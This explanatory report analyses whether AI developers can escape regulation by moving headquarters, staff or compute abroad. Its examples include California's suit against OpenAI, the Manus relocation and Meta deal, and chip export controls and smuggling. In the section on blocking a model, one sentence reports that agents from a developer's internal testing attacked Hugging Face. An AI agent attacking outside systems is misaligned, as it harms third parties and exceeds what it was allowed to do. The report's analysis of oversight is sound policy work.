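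A move would still affect which cases California's courts could hear. Under the US Constitution, courts in a company's home states can hear almost any claim against it. These are normally the states where it is incorporated and where it has its headquarters, which for OpenAI are Delaware and California. Courts in other states can hear only claims connected to what the company does there. If OpenAI moved its headquarters to Texas, California's courts could hear only claims connected to what it does in California.

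The present suit would probably continue, because it concerns things OpenAI did while it was based in San Francisco. The table shows how a move might affect future cases under these general rules.

| What California might seek | OpenAI moves its head office but still serves Californians | OpenAI also stops serving Californians |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for misleading Californian users | Still available | Available only for past conduct |
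| An order to stop offering a model in California | Still available | Nothing left to stop |
| An order to stop testing or training in another state | Doubtful unless the danger reaches California | Even more doubtful |
| Documents and testimony | Harder to get | Harder to get |

Penalties are the easiest remedy to enforce after a company moves. Courts in other states must generally honour a Californian judgment for money, although an old exception covers some penalties owed to a state. California could also collect from any assets or revenue OpenAI still had there.

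Orders about testing are less secure. California could argue that agents running in Texas endanger Californian hospitals and power grids, which is one of the risks the state is worried about. But the Supreme Court has not made clear how far one state can control conduct in another, and Texas might object to a California judge supervising a Texas laboratory. The orders would also be harder to enforce. A judge in San Francisco can fine or jail local managers who defy an order, but would need a Texas court's help to reach managers who live in Austin.

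A company may fail to cooperate even if its headquarters are in the state. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. California can ask its own courts to compel a company based in San Francisco to produce the rest, but it would often need another state's courts to compel witnesses who had moved away.

### Could California still block a model?

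The proposed court orders against risky models would depend more on location than the present suit does. In its October letter to California's governor, Anthropic suggested that independent evaluators report risks to the attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model if catastrophic harm seemed near. Stanciuc reports that such an order could stop the model's release, its use inside the company, or further work on it. In its letter, OpenAI backed shutdown controls and in-house auditors, but not these orders.

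A ban on releasing the model to Californians would still apply after a move, because it concerns business done in California. But internal use and further work on the model take place wherever the developer has its researchers and computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from that kind of internal testing. If a developer moved this work to Texas, California might be able to keep the model from its residents, but not to stop the developer from using it internally.

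California could write New York's test into such a law, which would then cover any model developed, deployed or operating partly in the state. This would give the attorney general a clear basis for acting against an out-of-state developer with customers in California. It would not settle whether a California court could halt all work on the model, or help against a developer that had left the California market. Only a federal order would clearly apply to a laboratory in any state.

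### SpaceX and xAI

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had its headquarters in California but built a huge data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. In early 2026 it merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, which had moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reports that the AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July. Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reports that Musk said in October it would become SpaceXSI, for "Super Intelligence".

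These moves changed some of the rules that apply. Texas law now governs disputes between SpaceX's shareholders and directors instead of Delaware law, and Tennessee officials decide whether the Memphis site may run gas turbines. But the data centre in Tennessee did not free xAI from California's AI laws. In December 2025 xAI asked a federal court to block a California law that requires AI companies to disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports xAI's argument that the law unconstitutionally destroys trade secrets. If training in Tennessee had put xAI beyond the law's reach, the company would have had less reason to sue. But xAI still had its headquarters in California at the time, so the case doesn't show what a complete move would have achieved.

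The merger with a Texan company has not kept the AI business out of Californian courts either. In November 2026 four advocacy groups filed suit in San Francisco against five AI developers under the unfair business practices law that Bonta also used. The defendants in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) include two SpaceX Super Intelligence companies. SpaceX may still argue that the court has no power over them.

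Developers that object to a state's AI law can challenge it in court, as xAI did, or ask the federal government to override it, and both options are cheaper than leaving. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that New York's and California's laws could conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation of AI. But a federal override might leave California's suit against OpenAI intact. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan, for example, targeted only AI-specific laws, while the suit's nuisance and unfair business practice claims rest on laws that apply to every industry.

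## Moving staff and technology: Manus between China and Singapore

OpenAI's executives only talked about leaving California, but Manus, an AI start-up from Beijing, moved its head office and core staff to Singapore in mid-2025. That December it sold itself to the American company Meta for about $2 billion or more. Four months later China ordered the companies to undo the sale, and by September 2026 Manus was independent again. Few AI companies have moved so completely, so it is a good test of what a home government can do after the people and technology have left. However, Manus was not escaping a sanction, and it was far smaller than a frontier developer.

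### The move

Manus's product is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as screening job applications or finding a flat within a budget. Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* summarises an interview in which a researcher at an institute under China's commerce ministry compared the agent to a manager because it splits a task into parts and hands them to different large language models. Manus relied at least partly on other companies' models, so it needed much less compute than a frontier developer and was easier to move.

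The legal publisher Chambers dates Manus's Beijing company to April 2022 and says engineers there reportedly developed the early version of the product. A Singapore company followed around 2023, so Manus already had a foreign registration when it released its agent in March 2025. That spring the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment, and one of its partners joined the board. The investment valued the business at $500 million, according to Caixin Global (2026).

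Manus did not publicly explain why it left China. KrASIA points to tightening Chinese regulation, American limits on selling advanced chips to China, and the difficulties a Chinese head office causes American investors. Since January 2025, US rules have restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies. According to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), investment funds responded by pressing companies with Chinese origins to close their Chinese businesses, move key staff abroad and stop serving Chinese customers.

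In the summer of 2025, Manus cut its mainland team from more than 120 people to about 40 core members, who moved to Singapore, and blocked Chinese users from its website, Asia Times reports. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, had grown to more than $100 million.

### The sale and its reversal

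Manus announced on 29 December 2025 that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, but press estimates ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta began building Manus's technology into its chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*.

On 8 January China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with rules on exports, data transfers and investment. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's main economic planning agency, announced a ban on the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. The one-sentence decision gave no reasons. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) notes that China had never before used these rules to reverse a completed deal.

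Meta complied and cut Manus's staff off from its internal data systems at the beginning of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August Manus said it would become independent again and delete some of the data users had generated since the sale. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that it was operating independently under its founders by early September. Under a plan described in now Finance's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, the Chinese technology company Tencent, early investors and Manus's managers would buy the business back for at least $2 billion. Tencent would be the largest shareholder but would not have control.

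The order could not restore everything. Chambers points out that shares can go back to their former owners, but that deleting all the shared data or separating the merged teams is much harder. Meta's engineers also had about five months to learn how Manus's technology worked, and presumably kept that knowledge.

### What gave Beijing its hold

China treated Meta's purchase of Manus, legally a Singaporean company, as foreign investment in a Chinese business under security review rules that took effect in 2021. The rules cover direct and indirect investment and require companies to file for review before a foreign investor takes "actual control" of a business in important information technology or other key technologies. An investor can have control with less than half the shares if it can materially influence the firm's decisions, personnel, finances or technology. Meta was buying the whole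 company, and state media reported that neither side had filed.

The order banned the acquisition of the Manus "project" and did not name a company. O'Melveny takes this as a sign that officials were focusing on the business that had grown up in China rather than the Singaporean entity. Commentaries in state media similarly argued that moving the head office did not make the business foreign, because Manus's algorithms, data and engineers had all originated in China. This is probably close to the official reasoning, but Chambers cautions that the decision sets out no legal test. The companies could not ask a court to require one, because Chinese law makes such decisions final.

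China used a broad power over ownership to act against the Meta-Manus deal, so officials did not have to show that any particular software was on its list of restricted technologies. Morgan Lewis explains that the list did not specifically cover large language models or AI agents, and that the export rules gave officials no power to undo a completed deal. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks officials were probably worried about technology exports too.

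The American rules on inversions exempt companies with substantial business in their new country. China went further and disregarded Manus's move even though the company's core staff had left. That establishes China's legal reach, but not its ability to enforce its decisions abroad. The NDRC had no police in Singapore or California, and Morgan Lewis argues that its enforcement power depended on what the founders, the company and the buyer still had in China.

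The founders may have mattered most, because a start-up whose two leaders could not leave China was worth much less to Meta. In March 2026 the NDRC summoned Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, to a meeting in Beijing. Both lived in Singapore, but they went. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), officials questioned them about the foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country. The Wall Street Journal also reported that officials had told the two men to stay, but described this as guidance rather than a formal ban. The commerce ministry said in April that it was not aware of the matter. In August the Financial Times reported that China planned to lift the restriction and that Xiao had told employees he would soon return to Singapore. The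 founders were therefore probably unable to leave for about five months, whatever the restriction's legal form.

Accounts conflict about what the company still had in China. Morgan Lewis says the original Chinese entity had been dissolved, while TechNode (2026) reported on the day of the order that two affiliated companies in Beijing were still active. TechNode's account seems more likely, because Meta had said in December that Manus would shut down its operations in China, which implies that it still had some. Xiao also owned 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025.

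Morgan Lewis also lists founders' family ties as a possible source of pressure, but gives no evidence that officials used them against Manus. Meta, the buyer, had revenue to lose if it defied the order. China blocks Meta's apps, but Chinese companies spend billions of dollars a year on its advertising to reach customers abroad. Outsiders cannot tell which of these ties decided the outcome.

### Singapore's position

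Singapore did not try to protect Manus. In July 2026 Chee Hong Tat, the minister for national development, said China's intervention had not broken Singaporean law. He added that the home country's government decides on national security grounds whether a technology company may leave for Singapore, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). He was presenting Singapore at the time as a stable base for companies to operate and raise capital.

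Chee said that Singapore respects the security concerns of both China and the United States, so it would presumably take the same view if Washington objected to an American developer's move. Other host countries might be less willing to accommodate such objections. But a small country that trades heavily with both powers has good reason not to quarrel with either over one company, even one it would like to host.

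### Would an earlier or fuller departure have worked?

Much of Manus's move worked. The company moved its core engineers, product and foreign customers to Singapore, and China issued no order against it in the five months between the move and the sale. State media later insisted that Chinese companies were free to expand abroad and that the "red line" was foreign control. Regulators reportedly told Manus that its operations would not suffer once it separated from Meta. China therefore seems to have tolerated the relocation but blocked the sale, where most of the money was.

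Leaving China before the engineers had built anything might have helped. If Xiao had hired his first team in Singapore in 2022, officials could not have said that the technology came from China. Waiting longer between the move and the sale would have helped less, because the agent would still have originated in China, although the company would gradually have replaced the old code. CTILS's *The Compliance of the Meta-Manus Transaction* argues that the review still covers a sale to a foreign buyer when the founders have first moved the business abroad by transferring it between companies they control.

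If the founders had cut ties more completely, by staying away from Beijing, closing every affiliate and selling to a buyer with no Chinese business, the NDRC could still have issued the same order, but with much less chance that anyone would obey it. The founders would also have had to give up visits home, possibly for good. Cutting ties can also provoke a government. Morgan Lewis warns that when a company stops serving Chinese customers to reassure American regulators, Chinese officials may treat this as evidence of a coordinated plan to extract technology.

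Meta and Manus might have done better by talking to the regulator first. The review rules allow companies to consult officials before filing, to change a deal during the review, and to accept conditions in return for approval. These steps are like the lower levels of an enforcement pyramid, and Chambers thinks a ban usually means negotiation has failed. Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* adds that companies often redesign or abandon a deal after an informal conversation. Meta and Manus completed their deal without filing, so by the time the review began, they could only discuss a deal that was already done.

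Kam (2026), in *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge*, sees the order as a sign that Chinese capital, talent and technology are hard to regulate once offshore. This is also a fair reading, since China had to reverse the sale months after it closed and succeeded partly because two people accepted an invitation to Beijing.

### Other companies and China's newer rules

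Manus was not the first AI company to leave China. HeyGen, which makes AI-generated video presenters, began in Shenzhen and had moved to Los Angeles before Manus released its agent. TikTok put its Asian headquarters in Singapore, partly in response to regulatory pressure, but the United States was not satisfied because TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, still had important operations in China. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or lose access to the American market, and ByteDance now holds just under 20% of that business. Neither the American nor the Chinese government accepted that a company stopped being Chinese because it was based in Singapore.

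Since the Manus case began, China has moved towards stopping such departures earlier. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was considering requiring leading AI start-ups to get government approval before accepting American investment. According to Withers, the securities regulator was tightening its treatment of "red chip" structures, in which an offshore holding company owns a Chinese business so that foreigners can invest in it. In May Bloomberg reported that China had restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek.

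New Chinese border rules took effect on 15 September. A citizen who breaks technology import or export rules may now face an exit ban if the breach endangers industrial or technological security, according to Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). It is unclear how often this will apply to AI engineers, since in May the list of restricted technologies still had no specific entry for their main products. But officials can interpret "technological security" broadly. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that the change alarmed ordinary citizens and foreign businesses.

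These measures make it harder for founders to leave once their companies are valuable. They may also encourage ambitious founders to leave before they have built anything, when the government has the least reason to stop them.

### What a researcher can take from an American laboratory

Technology can also leave a country when staff resign one by one, and American law mostly allows this. California voids nearly all non-compete clauses, which are contract terms that stop employees from joining a rival. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can stop a former employee from using an employer's secrets, but it can't bar her from a new job merely because of what she knows. A researcher could leave a San Francisco laboratory and, with the right visa, start at one in Singapore within days.

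She may take her general skill and experience, but not her employer's secrets, even if she has memorised them. For example, she may use the sense she has developed over years of when a training run is going wrong, but not the exact mix of data that her old employer found to work best after months of secret experiments. This boundary is hard to police because nobody can search her memory, and a good guess at the right mix looks much like a recollection of it.

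| What she might take | Is it lawful? | What it gives a new employer |
|---|---|---|
| General skill and experience | Yes | Fewer mistakes in training new models |
| Confidential results she remembers | No, but hard to prove | Fewer costly experiments |
| Code and internal documents | No | Perhaps months of engineering work |
| Model weights | No | The existing model, but not the ability to make the next one |

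Files are easier to protect, because copying them can leave a record. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime that carries up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. As with Manus's founders, though, prosecutors have far more power over someone who comes back or lives in a country that will extradite them.

Much of a developer's capability probably depends on what its staff know, though nobody has a good measure of how much. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from published papers alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who already had a working one. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and released a competing chatbot about two years later, but they left as a group and needed hundreds of millions of dollars from investors.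 A single researcher usually knows only part of how a laboratory trains its models, and that knowledge goes out of date as methods change.

Manus needed only about 40 of its mainland staff to carry on in Singapore. But they moved together, brought the company's code with them, and did not have to train a frontier model when they arrived.

A developer remains bound by a sanction when its staff resign. If a court halted training at a San Francisco laboratory, the company would still have to obey after half its researchers had left. The risk for the regulator is that those researchers could lawfully resume similar work for a developer in a country with lighter rules. They would start without their old employer's weights and code, and they would need an enormous amount of compute.

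## Moving compute: data centres, chips and capital

A developer that moved its whole operation abroad would need compute there, just as its departing researchers would. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, in data centres that can take years to complete and cost tens of billions of dollars. But developers mostly rent these data centres, so they can leave more easily than if they owned them.

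### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, leaving 18% for all other countries. American companies own part of that 18% too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and all five run data centres outside the United States.

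The table lists the five largest AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks. IT power is the electricity that the computing hardware can draw. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip commonly used as a yardstick.

| Data centre | State | Chip owner | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon (used by Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
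| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle (used by OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The data centre figures are estimates based on satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that about four in five of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

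All five sites are in the United States, but none is in California. The fact that data centres can't move therefore gives California little hold over developers. If OpenAI moved its offices from San Francisco to Austin, its chips in Abilene would run as before. The EU gains little hold either, because it hosts few frontier chips. Of the three regulators, only the US federal government has most of the hardware on its own territory.

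### What American developers use abroad

OpenAI has the most prominent foreign project, in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned 5-gigawatt (5,000 MW) campus, led by the Emirati company G42 and based on an agreement between the two governments. OpenAI is to use the first gigawatt. In *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW in December 2026 and the full gigawatt around January 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion. The full gigawatt would provide about 2 million H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 2 has now.

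These dates may be too optimistic, because they rely on a satellite image from November 2025, before the war with Iran. In March 2026 Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a month later Iran's armed forces named the OpenAI site as a target. Reuters reported in September that the UAE plans a network of smaller sites, some of them underground, but could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or how it would affect the schedule (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). Power is another constraint, because the full campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

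Two of the largest foreign sites on Epoch AI's list are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. But a chip's location does not show who uses it, because many customers rent computing power remotely, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes. US rules generally let Chinese companies rent chips outside China that they could not import, subject to some checks on the customer and the use.

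Anthropic's largest commitments are in the United States. In 2025 it announced $50 billion of data centres in Texas and New York (Anthropic, 2025). In August 2026 it agreed to pay $45 billion over six years to rent capacity from Nscale, according to Stanciuc (2026). Nscale is a London company, but the chips will be in West Virginia. Anthropic has also shown signs of interest abroad. The News International (2026) reports that it was recruiting for eight compute jobs in Australia and Japan.

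### How long a replacement takes

A company can ship its chips abroad, but not the building, the cooling or the connection to the power grid. Construction of the New Carlisle data centre is the best documented. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the start of land clearing to February 2024 and estimates what was running at each later stage.

| Date | Months since clearing began | IT power | H100-equivalents | Cost so far |
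|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 16 | 398 MW | 300,000 | $15.1 billion |
| December 2025 | 22 | 626 MW | 471,000 | $23.7 billion |
| March 2026 | 25 | 910 MW | 686,000 | $34.5 billion |
| October 2026 | 32 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | $39.3 billion |

This is fast for heavy construction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. A developer that began clearing land abroad in December 2026 and matched New Carlisle's pace would open its first buildings around April 2028 and complete its copy around August 2029. It would first need time to find land, power and a willing chip supplier. Builders outside the United States may be slower. A data centre in Ajman, another emirate, is more than a year late.

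By then the copy would have far less computing power than the largest sites. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's planned site in Shackelford County, Texas, to reach 4.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, about five times what New Carlisle has today.

A developer that moved abroad would not itself lose the $39.3 billion, because Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle. Most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI. Macquarie, an Australian investment group, and GIC, a Singaporean state fund, will finance some of Anthropic's new American data centres, and Anthropic will pay rent (Dina 2026, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*).

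The developer's exit cost therefore depends heavily on its contracts. If Anthropic paid Nscale in equal yearly instalments and left after two years with no right to cancel or sublet, it would still owe $30 billion. In practice, it could probably pass much of the capacity to another company, since demand for chips is high. It might lose more from the sales it could not make while waiting for new buildings. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion in May 2026, so losing a year's sales at that rate would cost more than building New Carlisle did.

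### Renting instead of building

Renting foreign capacity is far quicker. A developer can sign a contract with a cloud provider and copy its code and model weights to the new site within days, if the provider has enough spare chips. Anthropic has done something similar inside the United States. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that xAI opened in 2024 to train its own models. By February 2025 the site had about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

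Capacity on that scale is harder to find abroad. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If 18% of that is outside the United States and China, about 3 million H100-equivalents are spread over many other countries, and most are presumably in use. Replacing New Carlisle alone would take more than a quarter of them. A rich developer could outbid other tenants, and Epoch AI argues that the leading laboratories don't yet use much of the world's AI compute. But buying out thousands of smaller contracts would take time and drive up the price.

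A developer that moved its computing abroad to escape a federal order would still depend on a US company if it rented from Amazon in Dublin or Microsoft in Frankfurt. The CLOUD Act already makes such companies hand over data stored in Europe, and the US government could presumably require them to stop serving a particular customer. To avoid that risk, the developer would need a foreign cloud provider, but most of those need American chips.

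Renting compute abroad is most useful to a developer that wants to move only part of its work. It could run one disputed experiment in Japan and leave everything else in Texas. That may be enough to avoid a rule that covers only training done within the rule's jurisdiction.

### Could allies take in a frontier developer?

In early 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic led some Europeans to suggest that the company move to Europe. In March, Leicht argued in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that no group of Western democracies could host it soon. Anthropic had about a million Amazon chips coming into use through the project that includes New Carlisle, while the EU's joint supercomputing programme had a total of about 57,000 publicly owned accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI calculations. The most ambitious European project, a one-gigawatt French supercomputer, was still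 only a preliminary agreement, and the EU's planned "AI gigafactories" would not open before 2028.

The gap has probably widened since then. In October 2025, New Carlisle had nearly 500,000 chips, which provided about 300,000 H100-equivalents. It now has 818,000 H100-equivalents, which at the same ratio would be roughly 1.3 million chips. Even if every accelerator in Europe's public system matched an H100, the system would have only about 7% of New Carlisle's computing power.

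That comparison is somewhat unfair to Europe, because it sets a public research system against a private data centre and leaves out commercial clouds. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 21 gigawatts of compute by 2031, roughly twenty times New Carlisle's present power. In principle, that would be enough to host a developer of today's size. But it would be only about 5% of the world's compute, American companies may own much of it, and a frontier developer will probably need far more by then.

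Leicht also doubted that Anthropic could keep its American chips if it left. The US government could restrict both chip exports and remote access to chips in the United States. A developer that moved its head office to Paris but continued to train in Indiana would therefore still be exposed to the US government.

His other objection was financial. Anthropic was preparing to go public and hoped to do so before OpenAI. If it moved, it would have to persuade investors again and list on a smaller stock exchange with worse terms, while OpenAI went first. Later events partly support this. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion while based in San Francisco, and even London-based Nscale planned to list its shares in New York.

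Yet much of the money for AI is foreign. Macquarie and GIC are financing data centres for Anthropic, and *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Gulf funds are discussing a share in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round. A few such funds could pay for a developer's first campus abroad. Keeping the developer at the frontier would be harder, since the industry's capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year. Investors might also hesitate to back a company that had just quarrelled with the US government. The objection about the timing of a share sale will matter less once the companies have listed, though by then many of their shareholders will probably be American.

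Leicht concluded that a foreign invitation would give Anthropic no bargaining power, because the administration knew that the company could not leave. A bluff would therefore fail. This put the administration in a stronger position than California officials in 2025, who had to judge whether OpenAI might move its offices.

His argument assumes that the developer wants to keep up with its rivals, which is reasonable for a company choosing where to grow. But a developer that expects the federal government to stop its training would compare a small foreign cluster with no cluster at all, and might accept years of delay. The shortage of foreign compute therefore weakens threats to leave over fines and audits more than it deters flight from the most severe sanctions. The supply of new chips matters more in those severe cases.

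### Who supplies the chips

A few companies control each stage of chip production. Nvidia designs the chips that provide more than 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon design most of the rest. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures almost all leading AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three critical inputs: silicon wafers from TSMC's most advanced production lines, the packaging that joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. Companies in South Korea and the United States make nearly all of this memory. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the finest circuit patterns, and American and Japanese companies make much of the other chipmaking equipment.

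The United States uses this dependence to control chips that never enter the country. Under its foreign direct product rule, a product made abroad can require an American licence if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. For example, if TSMC makes an Nvidia chip in Taiwan and ships it elsewhere in Asia, the shipment could still need a licence from Washington because the factory relies on American machines and software. The United States can enforce the rule because TSMC would risk losing equipment and customers it needs to stay in business if it refused to comply. Control over access to dollars gave the United States similar power over Swiss banks.

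US export controls on chips depend on the destination, so a developer that moved to a friendly country might have no trouble at first. But the US government has changed the controls often. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped the number of advanced chips most countries could import. The Trump administration dropped it that May and announced the Abu Dhabi campus the same month. Reported export agreements allow G42 or Oracle to buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year for the UAE. If that figure is right, the US government largely determines how fast the campus can grow.

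A more recent rule also shows how the government could favour developers that stay. According to IFP, an American think tank, companies applying to sell certain chips to China must certify that the sale will not reduce supply for customers in the United States. If Congress extended this principle to other countries, a developer that moved abroad would have to wait for chips until its American rivals had been supplied.

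A developer with a foreign data centre could keep using it after Washington stopped further chip exports, although the data centre would need repairs and spare parts. But without new chips, the developer would quickly fall behind. The world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a developer with 5% of the total and no new chips would have 1.5% after one year and less than 0.5% after two.

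### Checking where chips are

To enforce these controls, officials need to know where chips go after the sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to check whether anyone has diverted them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements from the companies that hold the chips, and location signals.

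For these signals, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Messages travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means that the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A chip in Johor could pass this test with a server in Singapore, but one in Shanghai could not. The industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them.

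These checks would do little to stop an American developer from using its chips in a friendly country. They are meant to detect chips that have gone to "destinations of concern", and a chip sold lawfully to a company in France would still be where its licence allowed. The bill also would not let officials disable a chip remotely. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by supporters, quotes a clause under which the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that limits where a chip can run.

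Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that, under the version a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement and could choose periodic inspections, which are easier to evade than surprise visits. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would probably include the Chip Security Act, along with two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. The measures were not yet law on 3 December, when the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

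### How much gets through

China has obtained many chips despite the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total compute and roughly what xAI had at the time.

Smuggling on this scale could in principle supply one frontier developer, but only if that developer got all the chips. Moving them took many sellers and buyers, and the chips together would fill less than half of Colossus 2 today. Trade data suggest that more than $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, less than a tenth of New Carlisle's cost.

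An American developer that moved abroad would find smuggling harder than Chinese companies have. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, and small orders attract little attention. A developer that wanted hundreds of thousands of chips in one place would need a host government willing to offend Washington, and satellites could see the building. Epoch AI learns of large sites from sources such as company announcements and news reports, then studies them with satellite images, but says those below 100 MW are harder to find. Smuggling is a more plausible source of chips for a small group that wants to develop a dangerous model than for a company that wants to compete with OpenAI.

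### What could loosen the tie

Developers may come to need fewer chips for a given result. According to Stanford's report, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small open model, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, or weights, partly because its training data was better selected. But a small model that matches a larger one on a few tests may not match it in general, and the leading developers use more efficient methods to train even better models, so they still need huge sites.

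It does matter if the regulator fears a fixed level of ability, such as a model that can design a dangerous virus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first such model takes three months to train on all of New Carlisle's chips, and that the compute required falls by two thirds each year. Two years later, a developer could train an equivalent model in the same time on about 91,000 H100-equivalents. Many more countries could host a data centre of that size.

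Developers can also spread training across several data centres, as Google reported in 2023 that it had done for its first large Gemini model. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks average about 160 MW, so a developer could match New Carlisle with six or seven average sites if it could link them well. Capacity spread this way is easier to rent and harder for officials to notice. But this does not increase the supply of chips, and distant sites have to exchange large amounts of data during training. Answering customers' questions is easier to spread, because each request can run at a single site.

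Chinese chips are so far a poor alternative to American ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a large site in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei chips. It has 81,000 H100-equivalents, draws 170 MW and cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $48,000 at New Carlisle. The site also gets only about 60% as much computing from each megawatt as New Carlisle does. Cost might not deter a developer that had no other source of chips. But Chinese companies already want more chips than Huawei can make, and a developer that relied on Huawei would depend on the Chinese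 government instead of the US government.

American control over computing power could weaken most through data centres that developers build abroad with American approval. If Stargate UAE reaches a gigawatt in 2028, OpenAI will have access to about 2 million H100-equivalents outside the United States, without having to smuggle chips or wait for a data centre to be built. Washington could then refuse to license more chips, but the existing ones would be powerful enough to train and run advanced models for some time. The UAE's government would also have a say. G42 will probably own the chips, and it has a reason to side with Washington because it wants future shipments.

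### Regulatory flight

Researchers discussed these problems before the present building boom. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argued that compute is a good target for regulation because officials can detect it, count it and deny it to particular users, and because few companies supply it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposed that cloud companies help governments oversee the customers who train the largest models. Both papers considered the danger of regulatory flight, in which developers respond to one country's rules by moving their computing to another.

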